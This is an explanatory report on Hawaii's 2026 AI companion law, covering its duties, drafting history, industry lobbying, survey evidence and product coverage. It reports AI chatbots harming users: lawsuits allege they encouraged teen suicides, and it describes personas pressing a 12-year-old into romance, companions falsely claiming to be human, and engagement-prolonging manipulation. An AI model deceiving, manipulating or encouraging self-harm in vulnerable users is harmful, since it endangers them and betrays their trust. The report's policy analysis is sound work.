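# Hawaii's Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act (SB3001, Act 248 of 2026)

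## What the Act does and why Hawaii passed it

The Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) regulates AI companions, which are chatbots designed to sustain a human-like relationship with their users. Both chambers passed it on 6 May 2026 as Senate Bill 3001 (SB3001), and Governor Josh Green signed it on 14 July as Act 248. It was one of two bills on artificial intelligence that Green signed that day, and both took effect immediately, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Green approves bills that cracks down on artificial intelligence* (2026). The other concerns deepfakes, realistic AI imitations of a person's voice, face or likeness.

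The Act applies to operators, meaning those who develop an AI companion and make it available to the public. Operators must tell users that the companion is a machine wherever a reasonable person would take it for a human. They must adopt a protocol for referring users who write about suicide or self-harm to a crisis service, and use evidence-based methods to measure the risk of either. They must never present the companion as a provider of professional mental health care, and they must take reasonable measures against outputs that encourage serious violence toward others. If an operator knows, or is reasonably certain, that a user is under eighteen, it must also regularly remind the user that the companion is a machine, limit sexual content and tricks that prolong use, and provide tools for managing screen time. Operators must report annually to the state health department starting in 2028.

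The Act's duties apply only to AI companions, a much narrower class of systems than public descriptions suggest. The official announcement of the May vote, Hawaiʻi House Democrats' *Hawaiʻi State Legislature Passes SB3001 CD1*, described protections for "conversational artificial intelligence services". Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi State Legislature passes Artificial Intelligence Disclosure And Safety Act* repeated the phrase, and after the signing Maui News' *Gov. Green signs bills targeting ‘deepfakes’* (2026) still referred to "conversational AI systems". This language came from earlier drafts, which defined a conversational AI service as publicly available software that primarily simulates human conversation. Some of it also remains in the Act's statement of purpose, which refers to "conversational and companion-style" systems.

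### How an AI companion works

An AI companion runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict which words should come next. Justin Lai, an educational technologist at a girls' school on Oahu, explained the principle to a Senate committee on 14 January 2026 using the unfinished sentence "I went to the bank" (*Modern Chatbots Explained*, Lai 2026). The model treats "bank" as more likely to mean a riverbank if the earlier text is about fishing, and a financial bank if it is about deposits. Models of this kind underlie ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as well as Character.AI, a service on which people talk to fictional characters. These products differ in what each company builds on top of the model.

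The most visible addition is a persona. The operator or the user writes a description of a character, with a name, a temperament and perhaps a shared history with the user. The software sends this description to the model with each message, and the model replies in the character's voice. Companies can also fine-tune the model, training it further on chosen examples, so that its replies convey empathy, validation and curiosity. Lai's slides described the commercial result of this as "user keeps talking".

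A language model does not by itself retain a conversation once it ends, so the service stores facts about the user and gives the relevant ones back to the model in later sessions. A companion chatbot can then ask a student on Tuesday about the exam they were dreading on Monday. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *Companion chatbots* (2026) noted that these products generally learn their users' intimate details and preferences.

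Companions also send messages that invite the user back. Some are unprompted questions in the chat about the user's feelings, which the Act mentions in its definition of an AI companion. Others arrive outside the chat. Futurism, citing Washington Post reporting, described emails in which Character.AI urged an 11-year-old girl to "jump back in".

A general assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini runs on the same technology, but people mostly use it for tasks such as doing homework, writing a draft or answering a question. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, told the US Senate that the primary purpose of a companion is to meet social needs such as company, romance or mental health support (*Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025). The distinction is not always clear, because a user can prompt a general assistant to act as a friend or partner,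 as Lai pointed out to the senators.

Customer service bots used by members of CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, handle account inquiries, billing questions and product information, according to a letter CTIA filed for the same House hearing as the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026). Such a bot may converse fluently and have access to the customer's account history, but it isn't designed to build a relationship.

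### The legislature's concerns

Nearly all the reasons the Hawaii State Legislature gave in the Act's findings concern minors. Lawmakers feared that simulated emotion and companionship would confuse or harm young users, and that companies were using game-like features, emotional reinforcement and simulated attachment to lengthen young users' sessions. They noted that minors had relied on chatbots for mental health guidance or crisis help that the systems could not properly give. They also saw a risk that children would mistake a chatbot for a human or a sentient being, or be exposed to sexual content, grooming and encouragement of self-harm.

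In one finding, however, the legislature said it wanted to avoid forcing technology companies to collect identity documents to verify age. Lai had told the senators in January that a child can easily get past a box that asks for a date of birth, while uploads of official documents create a store of sensitive data for hackers to target. The finding helps explain why the Act does not require age checks.

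At the start of the same January briefing, Senator Jarrett Keohokalole, who chaired the committee, showed redacted screenshots of a 12-year-old Hawaii girl's conversations with personas on Character.AI, according to the transcript, Civil Beat's *Senate Standing Committee on Commerce and Consumer Protection* (2026). The girl's mother had supplied the screenshots. In one role-play, the persona kept pressing the girl for a romantic relationship. In another, a fictional boyfriend was physically aggressive and berated her for looking at posts of boys. Keohokalole said the girl appeared to have entered an adult age when she registered. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Legislators consider adding protections for children interacting with AI chatbots* (2026) added that she had told the program she was a child. Both accounts can be true, and together they make this a hard case for any rule that depends on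 what an operator knows about a user's age.

The screenshots are evidence from a parent, not findings by a court or regulator, though Keohokalole called them verified. They directly influenced the legislation. Civil Beat's *State Lawmakers Want To Protect Hawaiʻi Kids From AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Keohokalole said at the briefing he would introduce a bill to prevent a repetition. Congress had not taken the lead on regulating AI, and Representative Trish La Chica, who was planning her own bill, told Hawaiʻi Public Radio that it would be irresponsible to wait and see.

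### The evidence on young people's use

The statistic lawmakers heard most often was that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a Common Sense Media report, based this figure on a nationally representative survey of 1,060 teens aged 13 to 17, conducted in April and May 2025. The survey found that 52% of teens used companions at least a few times a month and 13% used them daily. A third used them for social interaction or relationships, which ranged from practicing conversation to romance, and 12% of all teens said they used them for emotional or mental health support.

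The share of teens who have used a product that the Act covers is unknown and probably lower than 72%. The definition that respondents read named Character.AI and Replika, but it also allowed them to count ChatGPT or Claude if they used those tools as companions. The slide with the 72% figure in the January briefing materials gave the sample size but not this definition.

Other results in the same survey are less alarming than the headline finding. More teens (46%) saw companions as tools or programs than used them socially, half distrusted their advice, and 80% of users spent more time with real friends than with companions. But 34% of users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, and 33% had chosen to discuss something important with a companion instead of a person. Robb and Mann argued that with use this common, even a low rate of harm, which the survey did not measure,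 would mean many harmed teenagers.

Common Sense Media also campaigns on the issue. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), the release that accompanied the survey, backed legislation to ban AI companions for minors. The organization's product tests bear more directly than the survey on the legislature's fear of deception. In *Social AI Companions*, its testers reported that companions often claimed to be real, to have feelings, and to eat or sleep.

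*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports a second national survey, conducted in February and March 2025, of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21. Of these, 13.1% said that in moments of sadness, anger or nervousness they had turned to generative AI for help or advice. Among those who had, 65.5% did so at least monthly and 92.7% found the advice somewhat or very helpful. The rate was much higher among the young adults in the sample (22.2%). The published weights imply a rate of roughly 8% for those aged 12 to 17, which is not far from the 12% in the Common Sense survey given the different ages and wording. The researchers did not ask which chatbots people had used or what the advice was, and users' belief that the advice helped is weak evidence that it was good.

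*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same team, surveyed 1,009 people of the same ages in November 2025. It was published in June 2026, between the vote and the signing. The share who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had risen to 19.2%, and 63.3% of those users had told no one. Some of the increase may come from the question, which now also covered feeling stressed. The increase also seems to be in occasional use. Of these users, 42.8% sought advice at least monthly, which is about 8% of all respondents and almost exactly the proportion in the earlier survey.

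Younger children also use the technology. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 67% had used AI chatbots. Of those who used any kind of AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, which is roughly a third of the full sample. This question covers more than mental health advice, so the figure does not show a fourfold rise in a year. Of the chatbot users, 17% said a chatbot had shown or told them something not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of those children had told a trusted adult. Lonelier children used AI more often, but the survey cannot show whether loneliness is a cause or an effect of that use.

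The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots*, expert guidance issued in November 2025, attributed the demand for chatbot support partly to loneliness, a shortage of providers and poor insurance coverage, and partly to the technology's low cost and easy access. Hawaii's Office of Wellness and Resilience, part of the governor's office, quoted the advisory to the House judiciary committee on 1 April 2026. In the quoted passages, the association warned that chatbots had already encouraged self-harm, eating disorders and delusional thinking in vulnerable people. It also acknowledged that for some young people a chatbot may be "their only private or psychologically safe outlet". A law that simply drove these users away could leave them without such an outlet.

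Most of this evidence is about chatbots in general. Both surveys by McBain and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Gemini as examples, and the association's advisory covers general-purpose chatbots and wellness apps. The evidence supports concern about young people's use of conversational AI more strongly than it supports singling out companion products.

### The lawsuits behind the debate

Two deaths came up repeatedly while the bill was before the legislature. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after extensive use of Character.AI, according to Aloha State Daily's *'AI psychosis' bills pass Senate, House committees* (2026). In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, his mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him to take his life and that the company was responsible for his death. Google was also a defendant. A federal judge let the case proceed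 in May 2025 despite an early constitutional objection, and the parties settled in January 2026, according to Reuters reports that the advocacy group Imua Alliance cited to the House committee. Because they settled, no jury decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They allege that ChatGPT helped him explore methods and acted as his "suicide coach", in the words of Tech Policy Press' *Transcript US Senate Hearing on Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*. Aloha State Daily reported that they also allege the chatbot repeatedly validated his suicidal thoughts. These are the parents' claims in *Raine v. OpenAI*, not court findings, and Imua Alliance reported no verdict or settlement when it cited the suit in April 2026. The Act applies less clearly to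 this case than to Garcia's because ChatGPT is a general assistant and would be covered only if it met the definition of an AI companion.

The only case the Hawaii State Legislature named in the Act was *State of New Mexico v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, which concerned social media. In March 2026, a jury found Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, liable for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. The jury ordered the company to pay $375 million in civil penalties under New Mexico's consumer protection laws. In its findings, the legislature also interpreted the trial evidence as showing that Meta intentionally made its platforms addictive for young people. The verdict is open to appeal and proves nothing about chatbots, but it gave Hawaii an example of a state using ordinary consumer law to hold a technology company accountable for harm to children.

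The Act relies on the same kind of law. It treats every violation as an unfair or deceptive act or practice (UDAP) in trade or commerce, which is unlawful under section 480-2 of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, the state's general consumer protection provision. The state's Office of Consumer Protection testified to lawmakers that section 480-2 does not require proof of intent.

The Act creates no private right of action, so injured people cannot sue under it. Only the Attorney General and the Office of Consumer Protection can enforce it. A family in the position of the Garcias or the Raines could still sue on other legal grounds.

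## How the bill changed between January and July 2026

The Hawaii Legislature rewrote SB3001 six times between January and May 2026. Each time a committee amends a bill, it issues a numbered draft, labeled SD in the Senate and HD in the House. When the two chambers pass different texts, a conference committee of members from both chambers negotiates a conference draft, or CD. Governor Green signed the conference draft of SB3001, CD1.

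Several provisions changed more than once. Reminders to minors went from hourly to every three hours and then back to hourly. Legislators removed limits on emotional manipulation in February, restored them in March and removed most of them again in conference. Summaries of earlier drafts therefore don't describe the law accurately.

| Version | Who is covered | Reminders to minors | Data rules | Limits on emotional manipulation of minors | Penalty clause | Annual reports go to | Effective date |
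|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | Conversational AI services, with six exemptions; guest users included | Hourly | None | Human-like claims, simulated dependence, romantic or sexual innuendo | $1,000 per violation, up to $1 million per operator | Commerce department, from 2027 | On approval |
| SD1 | Same exemptions; guests removed | Every three hours | For minors | None | Same | Commerce department, from 2028 | 2050 (duties from July 2027) |
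| SD2 | Same | Every three hours | For all users | None | Same | Same | Same |
| HD1 | Seventh exemption added, for customer service | Every three hours | None | None | Same | Same | Same |
| HD2 | All exemptions removed | Every three hours | None | Restored and expanded | Same | Same | 3000 (duties from July 2027) |
| HD3 | Same as HD2 | Every three hours | None | Kept, with definitions and one deletion | Same | Same | Same |
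| CD1 | AI companions only | Hourly | None | Only a ban on outputs that discourage leaving | None | Health department, from 2028 | On approval (14 July 2026) |

Every version let operators display a permanent disclaimer instead of the timed reminders. Every version also banned operators from giving minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to get them to use the service more.

### The Senate drafts

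Keohokalole and seven other Democrats sponsored the bill, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026). They introduced it on 23 January, nine days after the Senate briefing on chatbots. As introduced, the Hawaii State Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), whose title every later draft kept, covered conversational AI services even when people used them as guests. Its six exemptions included developer tools, tools for a narrow topic, and features inside other software that was not itself a conversational service. The last exemption was hard to reconcile with the main definition, which expressly included systems built into social media platforms and other applications.

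The Senate committees on commerce and consumer protection and on labor and technology held a joint hearing on 10 February. The state education and health departments and Google testified in support. The only opponent was Aidgentic, an automation agency that builds applications on other companies' models. It objected that the bill would make small operators liable for flaws in models they did not control, while the developers of those models would not be liable. The committees did not change the clause protecting model developers, and it is still in the Act.

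Two state agencies offered comments without taking a side. In *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026), the department's Office of Consumer Protection asked for limits on data collection, a clearer link to the state's general consumer law and money for enforcement. The Attorney General's office wanted the committees to delete the limits on human-like statements to minors, which it considered vague and open to a free speech challenge. It proposed replacing them with a narrower rule against a chatbot passing for a human while a user is in crisis.

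SD1 adopted the Attorney General's deletion and replacement. It also lengthened the reminder interval, removed guest users, and dropped the requirements that operators warn users the service might be unsuitable for minors and tell them about the operator's duty of care and liability. SD1 added rules barring operators from collecting more data from minors than they reasonably needed, using that data for targeted advertising, or profiling minors to increase engagement. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* (2026), the committees wanted to remove duplicative and vague provisions and bring the bill into line with similar laws in other states. Each committee approved the changes 3–0, according to vote records on PolicyRisk (2026).

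The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the next draft, SD2, by 5–0 on 4 March. It extended the data rules to users of all ages and expressly tied violations to section 480-2. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 3078* (2026) lists Google, the education department and three individuals as supporters at this stage, and no opponents. The full Senate passed SD2 by 25–0 on 10 March. FastDemocracy's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the minority leader, Brenton Awa, among the yes votes.

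### Why the drafts had dates of 2050 and 3000

SD1 set an effective date of 1 July 2050, and the House later changed it to 1 July 3000. Both dates were placeholders, and the committees wrote in their reports that they chose them "to encourage further discussion". Such a distant date marks a draft as unfinished and gives the other chamber a reason to amend it. Because both chambers must pass the same text, this usually leads to more negotiation.

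Every draft of SB3001 from SD1 to HD3 gave section 2, which contained all the operators' duties, an effective date of 1 July 2027. Read literally, the drafts delayed only the bill's short title and a few technical clauses until the placeholder date in the year 3000. The conference committee removed both dates, so the Act took effect almost a year earlier than an operator following the drafts would have expected.

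### The House drafts

The House Committee on Economic Development and Technology heard the bill on 18 March, according to testimony from the Hawaii State Department of Education (2026). State health bodies and two advocacy groups, Imua Alliance and Transparency Coalition, supported it. The trade association NetChoice (2026) opposed it, partly because of its "sweeping data privacy mandates". HD1 removed the data privacy rules and added the exemption for customer service bots. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1269-26* (2026) records both changes but gives no separate reason for either.

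HD1 no longer contained the bill's limits on targeted advertising and profiling. In testimony for the next hearing, on 24 March (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026), the technology industry group TechNet still objected to those limits, and Imua Alliance praised HD1 for them. The Office of Consumer Protection noticed the removal and pointed out that the definitions of "personal data" and "sensitive data" now had no purpose.

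The 24 March hearing before the House Committee on Consumer Protection and Commerce produced the largest expansion of the bill. HD2 removed all seven exemptions and restored and expanded the limits on emotional manipulation of minors. It also named the director of the Office of Consumer Protection as an enforcer alongside the Attorney General, and strengthened the bar on private lawsuits. The bill's critics had particularly objected to the exemption for features inside other software. Jai Jaisimha of Transparency Coalition warned that it would exempt Gemini and Meta AI. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, a youth-led advocacy group, warned that it would also exempt Snapchat's My AI, which he said appears at the top of every teenager's chat list.

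The committee's report, *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1484-26* (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026), lists the Young People's Alliance among the bill's supporters, but Tobin had written that he strongly opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. Witness lists in committee reports are useful, but they are not always a reliable record of what witnesses thought of the version they were testifying on.

Removing the exemptions brought in more opponents. On 1 April, CTIA and the broadband company Charter asked the House Committee on Judiciary and Hawaiian Affairs to restore the exemptions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology firms, opposed the bill and wanted its protections for minors to stop at thirteen, the age used in federal children's privacy law. The Entertainment Software Association opposed the bill unless lawmakers excluded video game characters.

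Supporters also had reservations. Aloha Independent Living Hawaii, a disability organization, asked lawmakers to ensure that safety protocols would not block people in crisis from accessible help. The education department backed every version it commented on, but said it strongly supported legislation that prevents students under eighteen from using companion-style systems, which no draft of SB3001 did.

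The judiciary committee accepted none of the industry's requests to narrow the bill. Its draft, HD3, mostly made changes that state agencies had requested. At the Office of Consumer Protection's request, it removed the words "knowingly or intentionally" from the ban on presenting a chatbot as a provider of professional mental health care. At the Attorney General's request, it deleted one limit on manipulation as redundant and defined four terms, including "emotional dependency" and "romantic relationship". The Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1829-26* (2026), dated 8 April, recommended passing HD3, and the House gave 48 hours' notice for action on Friday 10 April.

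### The conference draft

The Senate disagreed with the House's amendments, so the bill went to a conference committee. Its members were the chairs of the six committees that had amended the bill: Keohokalole, Brandon Elefante and Karl Rhoads for the Senate, and Scot Matayoshi, Greggor Ilagan and David Tarnas for the House.

The Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 95-26* (2026) lists seventeen amendments. The most far-reaching replaced references to conversational AI services with references to AI companions throughout the bill. The conferees also deleted most of the House's limits on emotional manipulation, along with the clause that let the state sue for up to $1 million per operator. They restored hourly reminders and required operators to measure the risk of self-harm as well as suicidal ideation, and to take reasonable measures against outputs that encourage users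 to seriously injure others. They also moved the annual reports from the commerce department to the health department's behavioral health administration.

The conference report is easy to misread because its opening summary describes the bill as it arrived from the House, with duties for "conversational artificial intelligence services" and reports to the commerce department. The amendments that changed both appear later in the report. This order may be one reason the older term still appears in public descriptions of the Act.

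The list of seventeen is also incomplete. A comparison of HD3 with the Hawaii State Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as enacted turns up at least three changes that the conferees did not list separately:

- An operator had been anyone who "develops or makes available" a service. In the Act it is a person who "develops and makes available" one.
- HD3 banned only statements that "explicitly" indicated that a chatbot was designed to provide professional mental health care. The Act omits "explicitly", which makes the ban broader.
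- HD3 provided that no person could bring a private action, whatever other laws might allow. The Act returns to the milder January wording, under which nothing in the section creates or supports a private right of action.

The conferees' last item covers "technical, nonsubstantive amendments", but changing "or" to "and" could decide whether the law applies to a company. The conferees also described a duty to make account tools available "automatically", but that word does not appear in the Act.

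The clerks' certificates attached to the Act record CD1's final passage on 6 May without vote counts.

Some of the most disputed provisions never changed. Every version defined a minor as anyone under eighteen and applied the special protections only if the operator knew or was reasonably certain that the user was a minor. Tobin and Jaisimha both wanted a standard of what an operator "should reasonably know", because a company that never asks about age could otherwise plead ignorance. Every version also ruled out private enforcement, despite both groups' objections.

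### What Google asked for and what it got

Google supported the bill at four of its five committee stages and proposed the most detailed list of amendments of any company. Comparing that list with the drafts gives limited evidence of Google's influence.

Google requested eight changes in its February testimony, and the committees granted five in full in SD1. They lengthened the reminder interval from one hour to three, which Google said would match California and New York. They removed guest users from the definition, since Google argued that a service could meet the requirements only for logged-in users. They deleted the phrase about systems integrated into other platforms, which Google feared would cover AI features in Google Maps and Google Docs. They also deleted the two notices to users and a separate protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm.

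SD1 partly met two more requests from Google. Google had asked for a year to prepare, and the July 2027 start date gave companies about that long. Google had also proposed changes to the paragraph on account tools. SD1 dropped the guarantee that parents of children under sixteen would have these tools and made their access depend on "relevant risks".

The committees refused the eighth request, which was Google's proposal to delete the clause that made violations unfair or deceptive practices. Google argued that the clause amounted to a private right of action. The Office of Consumer Protection had asked for a stronger version of the clause, and the committees sided with the office.

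Google's influence is the most likely explanation for some of these changes. In written testimony for the February hearing, only Google asked for three-hour reminders or the removal of guests. The committees also deleted the separate suicide protocol for the same reason Google gave, that it was "duplicative". But the deletion of limits on human-like statements came from the Attorney General. Google had not asked for it, and had even praised the bill for restricting simulated romance and claims of sentience.

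The spring requests are harder to interpret. On 24 March, Google proposed a single amendment, a new sentence on account tools, which the committee did not adopt. On 1 April, Google proposed the sentence again and asked the House to restore HD1's exemptions and delete a whole subparagraph. That subparagraph contained the new limits on emotional manipulation and an older ban on urging minors to engage in sexually explicit conduct. In testimony for the same hearing, the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General asked the House to delete only one item in the subparagraph, which it considered redundant, and to add definitions to clarify the rest, and HD3 followed those recommendations.

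Google had more success in conference. CD1 deleted the subparagraph except for the ban on urging sexual conduct, and it adopted Google's sentence on account tools almost unchanged. Google had proposed tools for minors and parents "to manage the account holder's screen time and account settings", and the Act uses the same phrase with "user's" in place of "account holder's". No previous draft had mentioned screen time, so the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence. The new sentence dropped privacy settings, but it also removed the condition that had made parents' access depend on risk, so it was not simply a concession to industry.

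The deletion of the limits on manipulation is weaker evidence of Google's influence, because the Attorney General had raised constitutional objections to similar wording in February and the conferees may have acted out of legal caution. CD1 also reversed two of Google's February gains, the longer reminder interval and the time to prepare. Google did not get the HD1 exemptions back either, although the switch to AI companions gave companies with general-purpose or customer service tools much of what they had wanted.

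The Office of Consumer Protection also got only some of what it asked for. It won the link to section 480-2 and the removal of the intent requirement, and the Act keeps both changes. The data rules it wanted lasted only until HD1. It also requested $450,000 to hire a technologist, an attorney and an investigator, but the Act contains no appropriation.

### The charge that industry wrote the bill

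Tobin told the House in March that bills with many of the same gaps had appeared in six states, including Hawaii, which suggested to him that someone had coordinated them. He cited an article in the AI publication Transformer that has the phrase "six states, one playbook" in its web address. He said he suspected Google of promoting the language, and warned that legislators might not know where it came from. On 1 April he wrote that technology lobbyists had "likely" written SB3001.

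Google's testimony at the two hearings did not address the accusation. It also misdescribed the bill. In February, Google praised the bill for giving tools to parents of children under thirteen, but the introduced bill set the age at sixteen. Google repeated the sentence in March and April, when the bill set no age at all. In March it also praised restrictions on romantic and sentient personas, which the Senate had removed a month earlier. This looks like stock testimony written for several similar bills. It fits Tobin's description of a company active in many states at once, but it does not show who drafted the Hawaii bill.

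Some evidence also counts against the accusation. The introduced bill required hourly reminders, covered guests and included a consumer protection clause, and Google tried to remove all three. If the bill began as a Google template, someone in Hawaii had already changed it in ways Google disliked. That could explain why the January definition contradicted itself, including integrated systems and then exempting many of them, but so could hurried copying from another state's law. The Senate committees said they wanted consistency with other states, and legislatures often borrow from one another.

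The resemblance between the bills makes a common source plausible, but it does not establish that the source was Google. Tobin described the link to Google as concerning and likely, but did not claim he could document it.

Advocates also supplied text for the bill. Tobin pasted a section of a rival House bill, HB1782, into his March testimony and suggested stricter edits to it. HD2's new limits on emotional manipulation follow the original section almost word for word, and the committee left out most of Tobin's stricter edits. He later told the judiciary committee that his side had "secured" the amendments.

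### The rival House bill

Youth advocates preferred a different bill, HB1782. Civil Beat's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence for the Protection of Minors* (2026) describes it as setting safeguards, oversight and penalties for minors' interactions with both AI companion systems and conversational AI services. It therefore covered more types of product than the Act but protected fewer people.

Unlike SB3001, HB1782 included a private right of action and provisions on age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or checking a user's age. If a service presented a material risk of harm to minors, its provider would have had to take "reasonable and proportionate" measures to keep them out where appropriate. HB1782 otherwise used the same test of knowledge or reasonable certainty as SB3001, but a company that had to assess age would have found it much harder to claim ignorance.

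The House passed HB1782 in March, after its judiciary committee accepted changes from the Attorney General. In the Senate, the labor and health committees heard the bill on 25 March, according to the Hawaii State Department of Education (2026). The commerce and judiciary committees heard it on 2 April, and the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General (2026) submitted written comments for that hearing. The Senate produced two drafts, the second of which still had an effective date of 1 July 3000. HB1782 never became law. Ungovr, a tracker of AI legislation, gives 8 May as the date it died, two days after the legislature passed SB3001.

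SB3001 nevertheless borrowed from HB1782. The limits on manipulation in HD2 came from that bill, and HD3's definitions probably did too. The Attorney General's proposed wording for those definitions referred to an "AI companion system", a term from HB1782 that SB3001 did not use at the time. The conferees deleted nearly all of the borrowed material but made AI companions the subject of the whole law.

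The conferees also added legislative findings, which no earlier draft of SB3001 had contained. The stated purpose of protecting people from "manipulative, deceptive, or unsafe design practices" repeats a phrase from the Attorney General's April testimony. The finding against mandatory collection of identity documents departs only partly from HB1782's approach to age. HB1782 called for age assurance consistent with privacy and data minimization, and a company can estimate age without asking for documents. The conferees knew HB1782's approach well, since at least five of the six chaired committees that had heard the bill.

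## Which products and companies are covered

The Act's duties apply only if a product is an AI companion and the company behind it is an operator. Most of them also protect only people who count as users. Of these three definitions, the first excludes the most. The Act defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" by doing three things:

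1. It retains information about earlier interactions or sessions, and about the user's preferences, to personalize the interaction and "facilitate ongoing engagement".
2. It asks "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response to what the user wrote.
3. It sustains an ongoing dialogue "concerning matters personal to the user".

The system must also use artificial intelligence, generative artificial intelligence or emotional recognition algorithms. This requirement excludes almost no products, because every modern chatbot uses artificial intelligence.

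### Design and relationship

The word "designed" makes the test depend on what a company built. A chatbot is not an AI companion just because a user treats it as a friend. Evidence of design could include persona text, the examples used to fine-tune the model, advertising, and internal documents about keeping users engaged. A product can meet the definition even if simulating a relationship is not its only or main purpose, so also helping with homework does not exempt it.

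HB1782, the rival House bill, had a looser test. A resident's April testimony on SB3001 quotes what appears to be the House bill's definition, which covered services "designed, marketed, or optimized" for ongoing social or emotional interaction. That wording would have let the state rely on a company's marketing alone, whereas under the Act marketing matters only as evidence of design.

"Sustained" suggests a relationship that outlasts a single conversation, though the Act sets no minimum. "Human or human-like relationship" is harder to define. Friendship and romance plainly qualify, but tutoring and therapy also involve human relationships in the ordinary sense, and the Act does not exclude either.

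### The three features

The Act joins the three features with "and", so on a plain reading a product must have all three to be covered. Elsewhere in the same section, the legislature used "or" for alternatives, such as a permanent disclaimer or timed reminders. However, section 1-18 of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, a general rule for interpreting the state's laws, allows "and" to be read as "or", and the reverse. The state could cite that rule to argue that the Act covers a product with only two of the features. That argument looks weak, because the legislature used the two words carefully here and had just replaced a much broader definition with this one.

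The first feature is memory, which probably means memory that persists between sessions. Every chatbot uses the earlier messages in a conversation when it replies, so if that counted, the requirement would exclude no chatbots. The memory must also serve to personalize the interaction and keep it going, which a stored billing history does not do.

The third feature depends on whether "personal" means intimate matters, such as feelings, health or family, or anything about the user, including quiz scores. The narrower meaning fits better in a definition about relationships.

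The second feature is the most restrictive. On the strictest reading, it covers only messages that the companion sends on its own initiative, such as an evening notification asking whether the user still feels sad. However, the phrase about going beyond a direct response implies that a question inside a reply can also count. If a user asks for a pasta recipe, and the companion provides one and then asks whether she is still upset with her sister, most people would call that question unprompted. If she had written that she'd had a terrible day, "How are you feeling now?" would be much closer to a direct response. A companion could ask many questions like the second one without clearly meeting the definition.

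The second feature also covers only questions. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance gave the House a list of manipulative lines that chatbots could use under the March draft. One was "I wish I could hold your hand right now", which is a statement. Another, "where were you yesterday?", is a question, but it may not be "emotion-based".

This creates a possible loophole. An operator could train its companion to make affectionate statements but never to ask unprompted questions about feelings. It could then keep the product's memory, persona and romantic role-play, and argue that it no longer owed any duty under the Act, including the duty to adopt a suicide protocol. Language models don't follow such instructions perfectly, but a few unprompted questions would not prove that the company had designed the system to ask them.

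A later bill published by the New York State Senate would instead restrict unprompted emotion-based questions, among other outputs. It would also restrict "content regarding the user's emotions", which would cover statements as well. A company that stopped producing such outputs would be complying with that bill, but in Hawaii the same change might mean that the law no longer covers the company.

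### How close the wording is to New York's

The conferees almost certainly took the definition from New York's 2025 companion law. The core text in the New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025) matches Hawaii's word for word, except that New York has "and/or" before "emotional recognition algorithms" and Hawaii has "or". The two laws differ in the text around that core.

New York specifies that human relationships include "intimate, romantic or platonic interactions or companionship", though it does not limit them to these. It also excludes three kinds of system:

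- those a business uses solely for customer service
- those "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance
- those a business uses solely for internal purposes or employee productivity

Hawaii's law is the only one of twelve state companion bot laws without exceptions for business bots or other narrow uses, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

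The missing exclusion hardly matters for a customer service bot, which wouldn't meet the core definition anyway. It matters more for general assistants. In New York, a company could argue that ChatGPT or Gemini is exempt because it is primarily a tool for research and efficiency, even if it has all three features. In Hawaii, the company would have to show that its product doesn't meet the core definition.

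Commentary on New York's law is a useful guide to Hawaii's because the core is the same. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* interprets New York's law as targeting systems that simulate companionship "rather than ordinary task-based chatbots". Adine Mitrani, in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, describes the covered systems as those "marketed as 'companions'", although the statute contains no marketing test. Both are law firm summaries for clients, and neither would bind a Hawaii court.

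### Testing the definition on products

The table applies the definition to seven products or product types. Most of the facts come from companies and advocates who testified on the bill, so an investigator would have to check them against how the products behave.

| Product | Likely result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Covered | Proof of unprompted emotional questions |
| Gemini or ChatGPT as a general assistant | Probably not covered | Whether the company designed it to simulate a relationship |
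| General assistant with a built-in companion persona | Probably covered | Whether the persona asks unprompted emotional questions |
| Snapchat's My AI | Uncertain | Design, and unprompted emotional questions |
| Tutoring bot | Probably not covered | Whether the dialogue concerns personal matters |
| Wellness bot with mood check-ins | Uncertain, but may well be covered | Whether it simulates a human-like relationship |
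| Phone company's service bot | Not covered | It lacks a simulated relationship and personal dialogue |

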